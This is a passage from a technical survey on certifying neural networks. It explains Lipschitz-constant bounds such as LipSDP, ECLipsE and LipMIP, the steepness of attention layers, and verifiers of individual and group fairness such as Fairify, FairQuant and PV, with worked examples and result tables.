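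Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite experiments in which the product was too high by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. They describe two further causes:

- **Inactive neurons.** If y = ReLU(1000·x) and z = ReLU(−1000·y), then z is always 0, but the product is a million.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, but it can make the product far larger. Choosing the scales well can therefore reduce the bound.

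The computed norms can also be wrong. In the Euclidean norm, a matrix's norm is its largest singular value, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles in the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference certifier for the abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

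### SeqLip and LipSDP

SeqLip and LipSDP bound the Euclidean constant. In that norm the product is already exact for the example network, since both layers have norm √2 and √2·√2 = 2. A network with one input shows the differences between the methods better:

g(x) = ReLU(2·x) − ReLU(x + b).

If b = −1, the slope is 2 for x between 0 and 1, so K = 2. If b = 1, the slope is always −1, 0 or 1, so K = 1.

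| Method | Bound for g |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Product after the best rescaling | 3 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.35 |
| SeqLip, LipSDP and ECLipsE | 2 |
| Exact computation | 2 for b = −1, 1 for b = 1 |

SeqLip, by Virmaux and Scaman, corrects the product for layers that stretch different directions. The direction that one matrix stretches most comes out as some direction u, while the next matrix stretches a direction v most. The product assumes that u and v coincide. In between, the ReLUs multiply each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1. In g, where each matrix stretches only one direction, the correction factor is

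max over slopes tᵢ in [0, 1] of |Σᵢ tᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢ|.

Here u = (2, 1)/√5 and v = (1, −1)/√2. The slopes (1, 0) give the largest factor, 2/√10, and so a bound of 2. The general formula adds terms for the other directions.

In wide layers with independent random directions, the factor approaches 1/π. Four pairs of neighbouring layers would then make the bound about 97 times smaller, but directions in trained networks are not independent. Finding the best slopes is also hard, so Virmaux and Scaman use a greedy search. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that this search can return a number below the true constant, so the method is not sound in practice.

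Their own method, LipSDP, starts from a slope restriction on the activation function φ:

α ≤ (φ(y) − φ(x))/(y − x) ≤ β for all x ≠ y.

This means a line through any two points of the function's graph has a slope between α and β. For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, so an input change of d gives an output change δ between 0 and d. Difference bounds use this rule, and LipSDP writes it as δ·(d − δ) ≥ 0.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let W⁰ be the hidden weights and W¹ the output weights. The method looks for the smallest ρ for which some diagonal matrix T with entries tᵢ ≥ 0 satisfies

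M = [[−ρ·I, W⁰ᵀ·T], [T·W⁰, −2·T + W¹ᵀ·W¹]] ⪯ 0.

The symbol ⪯ 0 means that vᵀ·M·v is never positive, whatever the vector v. If v consists of the input change Δ and the changes δᵢ in the neurons' outputs, this becomes

‖W¹·δ‖² − ρ·‖Δ‖² + 2·Σᵢ tᵢ·δᵢ·(dᵢ − δᵢ) ≤ 0.

The slope restriction makes the sum non-negative, so the squared output change ‖W¹·δ‖² is at most ρ·‖Δ‖², and K is at most √ρ. An optimization problem with this kind of matrix constraint is a semidefinite program, which solvers can optimize in polynomial time.

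For g, the weights t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 2 prove the bound with ρ = 4, because

4·Δ² − (δ₁ − δ₂)² = 2·δ₁·(2·Δ − δ₁) + 4·δ₂·(Δ − δ₂) + (2·Δ − δ₁ − δ₂)² + 2·δ₂².

Every term on the right is non-negative, so the output changes by at most 2·|Δ|. The constant b does not appear in this derivation, so LipSDP returns 2 for any b, even when the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that ignoring constants such as b can make the bound too high by a factor that grows with the number of neurons in a layer, and that this error can multiply across layers.

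Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight tᵢ per neuron, as above, and LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but looser. LipSDP-Network also couples pairs of neurons. It is unsound, although they presented it as the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows that LipSDP-Network can return an arbitrarily small number for a network that resembles a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

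On classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Its running time rose from 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to 735 seconds for one with a hidden layer of 3,000. The largest test network had 500 layers of 100 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which took 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying the bounds reintroduces the looseness of the product bound between pieces.

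A Euclidean bound can be weak for per-pixel tolerances. If each of n inputs can change by ε, the Euclidean distance can reach √n·ε, so the bound has to grow by a factor of √n. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that factor is 28.

### Polynomial optimization and exact computation

LiPopt, by Latorre and colleagues, works directly in the maximum norm. It uses the fact that the gradient is a polynomial in the slopes of the neurons. In the example network, let s₁ and s₂ be the two slopes, each between 0 and 1, and let t₁ and t₂ be the directions of the input change, each between −1 and 1. The quantity to maximise is

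t₁·(s₁ + s₂) + t₂·(s₁ − s₂).

For given slopes, the best directions give |s₁ + s₂| + |s₁ − s₂|, which is twice the larger slope. The maximum over all slopes is 2, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

Maximising a polynomial exactly is also hard in general. LiPopt therefore solves relaxed problems, whose answers can be too high but never too low. These problems stay small when the network has few connections between neurons, because the polynomial then contains fewer products of slopes. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) lists several possible relaxations, including semidefinite programs.

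For g, the corresponding expression is |2·s₁ − s₂|. It reaches its maximum of 2 only when the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. With b = 1 this never happens, because the second neuron is active whenever the first is. An exact method has to check which combinations of slopes inputs can produce.

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, does this with a MILP. Besides the usual variables for the input and the neurons, the MILP has variables for the slopes, and it ties each slope to the sign of the neuron's input. At 0, where ReLU has no derivative, it allows any slope between 0 and 1. Automatic differentiation software picks a single value there, which can give wrong constants. LipMIP handles the maximum norm and the sum-of-absolute-values norm, and it needs a bounded input region. On g, it finds a constant of 2 for b = −1 and 1 for b = 1. Luo and colleagues rank LipMIP and LipSDP as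 the methods with the strongest guarantees, but say they need considerably more computation than the others.

### Solving the semidefinite program layer by layer

For a deep network, LipSDP's matrix has a row of blocks for each layer, and each row involves only the neighbouring layers. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues use this pattern to replace the large constraint with many smaller ones without losing accuracy. But the number of constraints still grows with depth, and the solver has to satisfy them all together.

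ECLipsE handles one layer at a time. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, set out its steps:

1. Start with the matrix Ξ₁ = −I.
2. At layer l, choose a diagonal matrix Λₗ by solving a small semidefinite program that involves only Ξₗ and the weights of this layer and the next.
3. Compute Ξₗ₊₁ = −2·Λₗ − Λₗ·Wₗ·Ξₗ⁻¹·Wₗᵀ·Λₗ and move to the next layer.
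4. After the last layer, read the bound off the final matrix.

The matrix Ξ summarises all earlier layers, so memory use does not grow with depth and running time grows only linearly. On deep networks, ECLipsE can be thousands of times faster than solving the full program. However, it fixes each layer's weights without using any information from beyond the next layer, so those weights may not be the best for the network as a whole. Wang, Seiler and colleagues say the bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. With one hidden layer, as in g, working layer by layer does not loosen the bound.

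Instead of solving the small programs, ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same weight, 1/‖Wₗ·Ξₗ⁻¹·Wₗᵀ‖. For g this weight is 1/5 and the bound is √5.5 ≈ 2.35. This is looser than LipSDP's 2 but tighter than the product, which uses only the largest of the limits that Ξ keeps for each direction. Its running time hardly depends on depth. Later variants use other formulas for the weights and often give tighter bounds at similar speed.

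Kuang and colleagues compared ECLipsE with the product on a three-layer ReLU network for handwritten digits, with 100 neurons per layer:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

ECLipsE's bound is smaller than the plain product, which makes every safe radius about 50% larger. Rescaling alone achieves more than half of that reduction in about a tenth of the time. LipSDP was expected to take several times longer than ECLipsE. On some other networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimizer, the rescaled product was almost as small as the semidefinite methods' bounds.

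EP-LipSDP keeps the full program but solves it differently. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turn the matrix constraint into an eigenvalue problem that gradient-based methods can handle, aiming to scale to networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The reformulation has the same optimum as LipSDP, so it loses no tightness itself. It also needs much less memory than standard solvers, although Wang, Seiler and colleagues report that it needs more computation than ECLipsE-Fast. The product is still far easier to compute for the largest networks, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges.

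### Global and local constants

A global constant holds for all pairs of inputs, so the steepest part of the network determines every safe radius. A local constant covers only pairs within a chosen region and can be smaller. In the Euclidean norm, the example network has K = 2 overall but only √2 ≈ 1.41 above the diagonal, where x2 > x1. At (0.3, 0.9) the output is 1.2 and the margin is 0.2. The global constant gives a safe radius of 0.1 and the local one gives 0.14. The larger radius is valid because a disc of that size around the point stays above the diagonal, where the local constant applies.

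ECLipsE-Gen-Local computes such constants for a ball around a given input. Layer by layer, it bounds the range of each neuron's input and narrows the slope restriction to match. A ReLU that is always active on the ball has slope 1, one that is always inactive has slope 0, and an unstable one, which could be either, keeps the full range from 0 to 1. For g with b = −1 and x between 2 and 3, both neurons are always active, so the bound falls from 2 to the exact value, 1.

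Xu and Sivaranjani found that their bounds on the Lipschitz constant over a ball of inputs approach the size of the gradient at the centre as the ball shrinks. The amount of computation grows linearly with the network's depth, and a version that doesn't use semidefinite programs gives tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. But each new region needs a new computation, and the advantage shrinks as the region grows.

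CLEVER samples gradients near an input and extrapolates to the largest one. It works on large networks, but it only estimates the local Lipschitz constant, so it cannot certify a radius.

### Why standard attention has no global constant

Language models use attention layers, which replace each token (a list of numbers representing a piece of text) with a weighted average of all tokens. In standard dot-product attention, the weights come from a softmax over products of tokens. Because these weights depend on the input, the layer can be arbitrarily steep.

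Consider three tokens that are single numbers, q, r and −r, and set all the layer's learned weights to 1. The output for the first token is

(q·exp(q²) + r·exp(q·r) − r·exp(−q·r)) / (exp(q²) + exp(q·r) + exp(−q·r)).

At q = 0 the three tokens have equal weight and the output is 0. A small increase in q shifts weight from −r to r by an amount proportional to r. The distance between these two values is also proportional to r, so the change in the output grows with r². The slope at q = 0 is (1 + 2·r²)/3, which is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all r.

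The Lipschitz constant of attention is finite on a bounded region. Luo and colleagues quote a bound for inputs of norm at most R that, when R is large, grows with R² and with the square root of the number of tokens. Normalising the tokens before attention limits their size, but standard layer normalisation is itself extremely steep when a token's entries are nearly equal.

Some designs replace the product of tokens with a squared distance or a cosine similarity, which makes a finite Lipschitz constant possible. The bound for squared distances worsens as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built from attention layers, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

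### Networks with a constant fixed by design

Instead of bounding K after training, developers can give every layer a constant of at most 1, for example by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal so that it preserves lengths. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, and training can focus on enlarging the margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin can fall to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. One recent design, LipNeXt, extends the approach to models with a billion parameters. Doubling the training set also raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five percentage points, and adding generated images has raised it by up to eight. Training can even make the simple product useful. Kuang and colleagues trained networks with sine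 and cosine activations under a limit on the product, and for most limits tested, these networks had a lower classification loss than four leading designs, including ones based on semidefinite programs.

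## Certificates of individual fairness

Individual fairness requires a decision system to treat similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues proposed the idea in 2012 as a Lipschitz condition, under which the outcomes for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. That distance should reflect only differences that matter for the decision, and choosing it is difficult. Most verifiers therefore check a simpler rule, that changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision:

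for all s, s′, n: class f(s, n) = class f(s′, n),

where s is the protected attribute and n stands for all other inputs.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) adds two variants. The relaxed version also lets some other inputs differ slightly, so it might compare a woman with a man up to five years older or younger. The targeted version limits the rule to a chosen part of the population, such as salespeople who work more than 50 hours a week.

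In the example network, suppose x2 is again a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1, and an applicant is approved when the output is at least 1.5. For x2 = 0 the output is 2·x1, so approval requires x1 ≥ 0.75. For x2 = 1 the output is x1 + 1, so approval requires only x1 ≥ 0.5. When x1 is between 0.5 and 0.75, the decision depends on x2. If x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of applicants are in this range. The network breaks the rule, but a verifier can certify that the other three quarters would get the same decision with either value of x2. Under the relaxed version, with a tolerance of 0.05 in x1, the affected share rises to 30%.

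### Dividing applicants into boxes

Libra, an early tool by Urban and colleagues (2020), divides the input space and analyses the network forwards and backwards to find regions where the decision may depend on the protected attribute, but it gives no counterexamples. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) report in *FairQuant* that Libra needs several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, even on several processors.

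Fairify works in three steps:

1. It cuts wide input ranges into pieces. This gives 201 boxes for a set of German credit data and 16,000 for the Adult data set, which is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.
2. Within each box, it uses interval bounds and small solver queries to find neurons that are never active. Removing them doesn't change any decision in the box.
3. It gives two copies of the smaller network to an SMT solver, which looks for two people who differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions.

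If the solver takes more than 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that appear inactive in simulated runs. Removing them can change the network's decisions, so the proof covers only the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that network instead of the original.

Fairify was tested on 25 networks with up to about 300 hidden neurons. The solver alone settled one within 30 hours. Fairify found counterexamples for 19 within 30 minutes each, left six open and proved none fair. With twice the time and smaller input boxes, it found counterexamples for three of the six. Finding a single counterexample is much easier than proving every box fair. On 11 of the 12 income networks, Fairify had settled less than 1% of the boxes when time ran out.

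FairQuant measures how much of the input space is fair. For each box of inputs, it computes bounds on the output for each group. If all the bounds are on the same side of the decision threshold, the box is certified. If one group's bounds are above the threshold and the other's are below it, the box is falsified, which means that everyone in it would get a different decision if their protected attribute changed. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the box along the input that seems to affect the output most.

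In the example, fixing x2 makes both neurons stable, so the bounds are exact. Over the whole range of x1, the outputs are [0, 2] for one group and [1, 2] for the other, which neither certifies nor falsifies fairness over that range. Splitting the range at 0.5 certifies the lower half, where everyone is refused. Splitting the upper half at 0.75 falsifies the part below 0.75 and certifies the part above it. These two splits give the exact answer of 75% certified and 25% falsified, apart from single points where the boxes meet.

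Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on 32 networks. The table shows six of them, with shares in percent. The Compas data concern the risk of reoffending.

| Data and hidden neurons | Inputs | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | Falsified by FairQuant | Undecided by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, 80 | 16 | 10.0 | 94.2 | 0 | 5.8 | 5 s |
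| German credit, 50 | 20 | 0 | 32.7 | 0 | 67.3 | 10 s |
| German credit, 124 | 20 | 0 | 99.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 s |
| Adult income, 128 | 13 | 0 | 19.1 | 0 | 80.9 | 4 min |
| Compas, 24 | 6 | 80.0 | 97.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.01 s |
| Compas, 10,000 | 6 | 0 | 97.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 101 s |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, and Fairify found them for 20. A network with a falsified share of 0 can still be unfair. On the income network in the table, FairQuant found 71,012 counterexamples but no box in which everyone's decision would change.

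The number of inputs matters more here than the number of neurons. FairQuant halves a box at most 20 times, and after 15 cuts it stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. Fifteen cuts leave at least four of 19 unprotected inputs uncut, but they are enough to cut each of the five unprotected inputs in the Compas data three times.

A high certified share can also be trivial, because a network that gives everyone the same answer is always individually fair. The 124-neuron credit network is 69% accurate, about the same as a network that gives everyone the more common answer.

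FairQuant also loses precision by bounding the two groups' outputs separately. Even if a network's output doesn't depend on the protected attribute, a box that crosses the decision boundary stays undecided. A bound on the difference between the two outputs would be zero and would settle every box at once. Kim and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN on a merged network containing two copies of the original. It found counterexamples in seconds, but a counterexample shows only that a network is unfair for some input.

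### Allowing other differences

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) applies a complete verifier to a product network built by self-composition. Each input has its own tolerance, so the same tool can check both the basic and relaxed versions of individual fairness. The paper reports the share of combinations of categorical inputs, such as occupation and marital status, for which no counterexample exists. These shares aren't comparable with FairQuant's because a single unfair pair disqualifies a whole combination.

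The relaxed version has the same problem as the strictest definition of global robustness. A network passes only if it gives the same answer along any chain of small steps. So for each combination that CertiFair certifies under the relaxed version, the decision cannot depend on numerical inputs such as age or working hours. Khedr and Shoukry trained one income network that passes for every combination, so its decisions must depend only on the categorical inputs. Its accuracy is 82.3%.

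*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by limiting the change in the predicted probability instead of the decision. It uses the (ε, δ) definition of global robustness, with a distance d designed for fairness.

A MILP finds the smallest δ for a given ε, which requires approximating the sigmoid function that turns the final score into a probability. With 32 grid points, the approximation error is about 10⁻⁵. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound is still valid.

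The distance d can simply give the protected attribute zero weight, or it can be learned from data. In the learned version, a simple model first predicts the protected attribute from the other inputs. Its weights define a direction, and the distance ignores changes along that direction. Suppose the model gives income a weight of 0.6 and a postcode score a weight of 0.8. The distance is then

d = |0.8·Δincome − 0.6·Δpostcode|.

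Two applicants whose incomes differ by 0.6 and whose postcode scores differ by 0.8 in the same direction have distance 0, so they count as identical.

Benussi and colleagues tested this on networks that did not receive the protected attributes as inputs. With ε = 0.25, the bound on the probability difference exceeded 0.5 for every network. A difference that large puts two people on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. The method gave useful bounds within three minutes for networks with thousands of neurons, but the bounds tended to be higher for larger networks.

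As with global robustness, a small δ doesn't rule out different decisions near the threshold, and rescaling the scores can shrink δ without changing any decision.

### One person or the whole input space

A local certificate covers one person. It needs no verifier for the basic rule, because anyone can run the network once with each value of the protected attribute. In the example, an applicant with x1 = 0.9 is approved either way, and one with x1 = 0.6 is approved only if x2 = 1. A verifier becomes useful when the other inputs may vary too.

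Local certificates for everyone in a data set don't guarantee fair treatment of a new applicant. Khedr and Shoukry compared local and global certification on the income data. With a tolerance of 0.03, a network passed all local checks around the training examples, but only 66% of the combinations of categorical inputs had a global certificate. With a tolerance of 0.05, 81% of the local checks passed and 6% of the combinations had a global certificate. The global share was 66% again at a tolerance of 0.1. Since a larger tolerance can't raise this share for a single network, the results probably come from separately trained networks.

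### Fairness by training

Khedr and Shoukry also train networks to be fair by adding a penalty based on an upper bound on the difference between two outputs. The table shows the results for the basic rule, in percent, before and after the penalty is added.

| Data | Accuracy | Certified combinations | People with a positive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 84.6 → 82.3 | 1.8 → 97.9 | 20.8 → 18.1 |
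| German credit | 75.3 → 72.7 | 14.8 → 92.6 | 79.0 → 83.1 |
| Compas | 68.3 → 65.1 | 47.2 → 100 | 61.6 → 66.0 |
| Law school | 87.6 → 84.9 | 34.2 → 70.1 | 21.4 → 17.5 |

The penalty bounds the difference between any two people's scores, whether or not the people are similar, so training can reduce it by moving all scores closer together. If the penalty reached zero, everyone would get the same answer. Khedr and Shoukry report the share of positive predictions to reveal such cases. For the relaxed rule on the law school data, this share fell from 21.5% to 9.1%.

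For each person in the training data, Benussi and colleagues use a MILP to find the similar person whose predicted probability differs most, and train the network to reduce that difference. Nine hours of training reduced δ to 0.0007 for an income-prediction network with 100 hidden neurons. SenSR, an earlier method that uses gradients to search for such pairs, reached 0.042.

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) checked how often decisions change when only the protected attribute changes. With Benussi and colleagues' method, changing age altered the decision for 16.5% of test applicants in the credit data, compared with 11.5% under ordinary training. A small bound on the probability difference therefore did not make decisions consistent.

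Zhang and Sun's own method starts with a provably fair network and tries to keep it fair throughout training. Fairify proved the basic rule for the initial networks on all six data sets, taking 38 minutes for the income data. The initial network for the income data was 75.4% accurate, but about 76% of people in that data earn $50,000 or less, so the network may have given everyone the same answer.

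During training, the method sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a random other value. If the average gradient of each weight favours no value of the attribute, the update should add no dependence on it. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- It concerns the average over all possible random replacements, but a real training run uses only one set of them.
- Updates must be small enough for a linear approximation.
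- The variance of the neurons' values must approach zero.
- Some replacement probability must satisfy the equations that balance the gradients.

A linear score illustrates why the first assumption matters. Suppose the weight of the protected attribute starts at zero, and a coin toss sets the attribute to −1 or 1 for each person. The expected change in the weight is zero, but even if all 64 people in a batch affect it equally strongly, the tosses split evenly in only about one batch in ten. The weight therefore drifts away from zero, and people very close to the threshold can get different decisions.

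In their theorem, Zhang and Sun state only that the network is "expected to be individually fair" after one update. They later drop this qualification and claim a guarantee for the trained network. They checked the trained networks only on test data, where changing the protected attribute never changed a decision. This result is useful evidence, but proving fairness over the whole input space would require running a verifier on the trained networks. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points on the Compas data and by at most half a point on the other datasets. Training took 2% longer than usual.

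### Certificates for language models

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) certified small text classifiers. They turned the records in the income data into sentences and trained transformers to predict income from them. Before the main training, they adjusted the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, so that words such as "male" and "female" lay close together.

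For each sentence, a verifier based on zonotopes finds how far all the embeddings can move without changing the prediction. If that distance is at least as large as the largest distance between related gender words, swapping those words cannot change the prediction. With eight transformer blocks, 90% of 50 test sentences received a certificate. With ten blocks, only 12% did, although both models were 88% accurate. The larger model may be less fair, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because it was too large to verify.

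Models trained without gender information were 82% to 83% accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that gender can play a legitimate role in prediction. But their embeddings make the gender words nearly indistinguishable, so it is unclear how those words alone could add five or six percentage points of accuracy.

Certificates for large language models are statistical. LLMCert-B, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), draws random sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, checks whether the model's answers show bias, and computes limits on the probability of a biased result. For example, if 50 draws produced no biased result, the probability would be below about 6% with 95% confidence. The method only requires running the model, so it works on models of any size. However, the result applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts and depends on the test for bias. It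 also can't exclude rare prompts that reliably produce biased answers.

### Proxies, distances and impossible people

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs automatically satisfies the basic rule, but the network can still discriminate through correlated inputs, such as a postcode that predicts race. A certificate for the basic rule therefore rules out only direct use of the attribute. Khedr and Shoukry point out that discrimination occurs in housing, criminal justice and education even where systems don't use protected attributes explicitly.

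The learned distance used by Benussi and colleagues partly addresses this problem. It treats people as similar even when they differ in inputs that predict the protected attribute, but its simple model can miss complicated correlations. It can also ignore relevant differences. If income predicts sex, the distance may treat people with high and low incomes as similar, and a lender would have to predict similar probabilities of repayment for them. Whether that is fair depends on what the lender should be allowed to consider, which can't be learned from the data.

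Someone also has to choose the protected attributes, the type of distance and the tolerance. Benussi and colleagues make the choice of tolerance easier to examine by computing δ for a range of values of ε. Even the basic rule depends on how the data describe people. Kim and colleagues reduced race to "white" and "non-white" in the Compas data, so their certificates don't cover differences in treatment between non-white groups.

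Finally, most points in the input space don't describe real people. The German credit data contain 1,000 people, but the input space has more than 435 trillion combinations of values. One of Fairify's boxes for the income data covers people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. The box also includes two inputs that record education and can contradict each other. Changing only a person's sex can create another contradiction, because the data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife.

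As with images that look like noise, this doesn't weaken a proof that covers every combination. Counterexamples and percentages are less reliable, because an unfair pair may be impossible and a certified share of 90% may leave out many real applicants. Biswas and Rajan's targeted version can exclude some impossible cases if someone can describe them with linear constraints. Kim and colleagues say that FairQuant could weight each box by the number of people in it instead of its volume. This would make the certified share more meaningful, but it would require a model of the population, as a proof of group fairness does.

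## Group fairness as a statement about probabilities

Demographic parity compares approval rates. It requires people in a disadvantaged group to get a "yes" nearly as often as people in an advantaged one:

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ.

Usually, γ is 0.8. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) traces this value to the "80% rule", a legal guideline for avoiding discrimination in hiring. Some tools instead limit the difference between the rates, often to ten percentage points, and the two versions can disagree. Rates of 1% and 5% meet the ten-point limit but fail the 80% rule, since they differ by four points and their ratio is 0.2. The reverse is true of 78% and 90%, which differ by 12 points and have a ratio of 0.87.

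In the example network, x2 is still the protected attribute and 1.5 is still the approval threshold, so applicants need x1 ≥ 0.75 if x2 = 0 and x1 ≥ 0.5 if x2 = 1. If x1 is uniform on [0, 1], the approval rates are 0.25 and 0.5, so their ratio is 0.5 and the network fails parity.

No pair of applicants can show this, because group rates also depend on the population. If x1 were uniform on [0.5, 1] in the group with x2 = 0, half of that group would get a "yes" and the ratio would be 1. The verifier therefore needs a population model, a probability distribution over applicants.

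### Equal treatment and equal rates

In that last population, the network satisfies parity but breaks the basic rule of individual fairness. Every applicant with x2 = 0 who gets a "no" would get a "yes" with x2 = 1.

Parity can also fail when the network's decisions don't depend on x2. Suppose the network approves people in both groups exactly when x1 ≥ 0.5. If x1 is uniform on [0, 1] in one group and on [0, 0.8] in the other, the approval rates are 0.5 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Their ratio is 0.75, so parity fails.

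Whether this second case is unfair depends on what x1 measures and why the groups differ in it. Some definitions try to account for this. Equal opportunity, for example, compares approval rates only among qualified people, so a group with fewer qualified applicants can have a lower overall rate. The population model then also has to describe who is qualified.

### Adding up boxes

FairSquare, a tool that Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, treats a group's approval rate as the volume of the region of input space that the group's approved applicants fill, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. The region can have a complicated shape, but the probability of a box is easy to compute.

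In the procedure described in *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), an SMT solver searches for non-overlapping boxes that lie entirely inside the region. Their total probability is a lower bound on the rate, and every new box raises it. Doing the same for applicants who get a "no" gives an upper bound. The boxes also serve as a certificate, since anyone can recompute their probabilities and check that they lie in the right region.

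A hiring rule that Bastani and colleagues adapted from FairSquare's is simple enough to check by hand. Candidates get an offer if their college ranks in the top five or they have more than five years of experience. College rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for everyone. Experience is also normal, with a standard deviation of 5 years and a mean of 15 for men and 10 for women. Two boxes contain all the offers:

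| Box | Probability for men | Probability for women |
|---|---|---|
| More than five years of experience, any college | 0.9772 | 0.8413 |
| At most five years of experience, top-five college | 0.0005 | 0.0036 |
| Total | 0.978 | 0.845 |

The rule does not use gender, but the ratio is still 0.86, which passes at a threshold of 0.8 and fails at 0.9. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) reports a similar case, in which FairSquare proved a ratio above 0.9 for a modified hiring program. According to *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023), the modification made the program less sensitive to a feature that depends directly on group membership.

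FairSquare is slow. The largest network in its benchmark has three inputs and two hidden neurons. When those inputs depended on each other, FairSquare did not finish within 15 minutes.

### Branch and bound on probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replace the solver with bound propagation. Their tool, PV, starts with the whole input space as one undecided box and with bounds of 0 and 1 on each rate. It then repeats four steps:

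1. Choose the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each of them.
3. If everyone in a box gets a "yes", add the box's probability to the lower bound. If everyone gets a "no", subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Split the boxes that remain undecided, unless the bounds already settle the ratio.

In the example, PV would cut the range of x1 in half, then cut the undecided half in half, and so on:

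| Rounds of splitting | Approval rate, x2 = 0 | Approval rate, x2 = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.4 to 0.75 |

After three rounds, the ratio is at most 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. This refutes parity, although neither rate is known exactly. For x2 = 0, the box from 0.625 to 0.75 is still undecided because its last point gets a "yes" and the rest get a "no". Each further round halves the undecided part.

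The bounds are valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues also prove that PV eventually finds an answer if the ratio doesn't equal γ exactly and outputs on the decision threshold have probability zero. The proof requires a splitting rule that eventually cuts every input. The rule that worked best in their tests doesn't guarantee this, but a slightly slower variant does.

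With γ = 0.85, PV solved each of 18 problems from FairSquare's benchmark in under a minute. FairSquare solved 14 of them within its 15-minute limit. On those 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

Boetius and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. Its networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. The networks in the table have ten hidden neurons each.

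| Inputs | Possible combinations of values | PV's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 3.7 min |
| 5 | 190,000 | 6.1 min |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 11 min |
| 7 | 31 million | 22 min |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | not finished after 1 hour |

Every network with one to seven inputs fails parity. The network whose only input is sex predicts a high income for every man and for no woman. From four inputs to seven, the number of combinations of input values grew about 800-fold, while verification time grew sixfold. With up to three inputs, running the network on every combination was faster.

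Network size hardly affected PV's running time. With four inputs, PV took about as long for a layer of 10,000 neurons as for a layer of ten. But the larger networks were no more accurate, and Boetius and colleagues point out that the larger networks' decision boundaries may be no more complicated.

PV splits inputs because that produces boxes. The strongest ordinary verifiers split on the sign of a neuron, which produces slanted regions whose probability is much harder to compute than a box's. *BaB-prob* (2025) nevertheless uses neuron splitting for probabilities.

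### Sampling applicants

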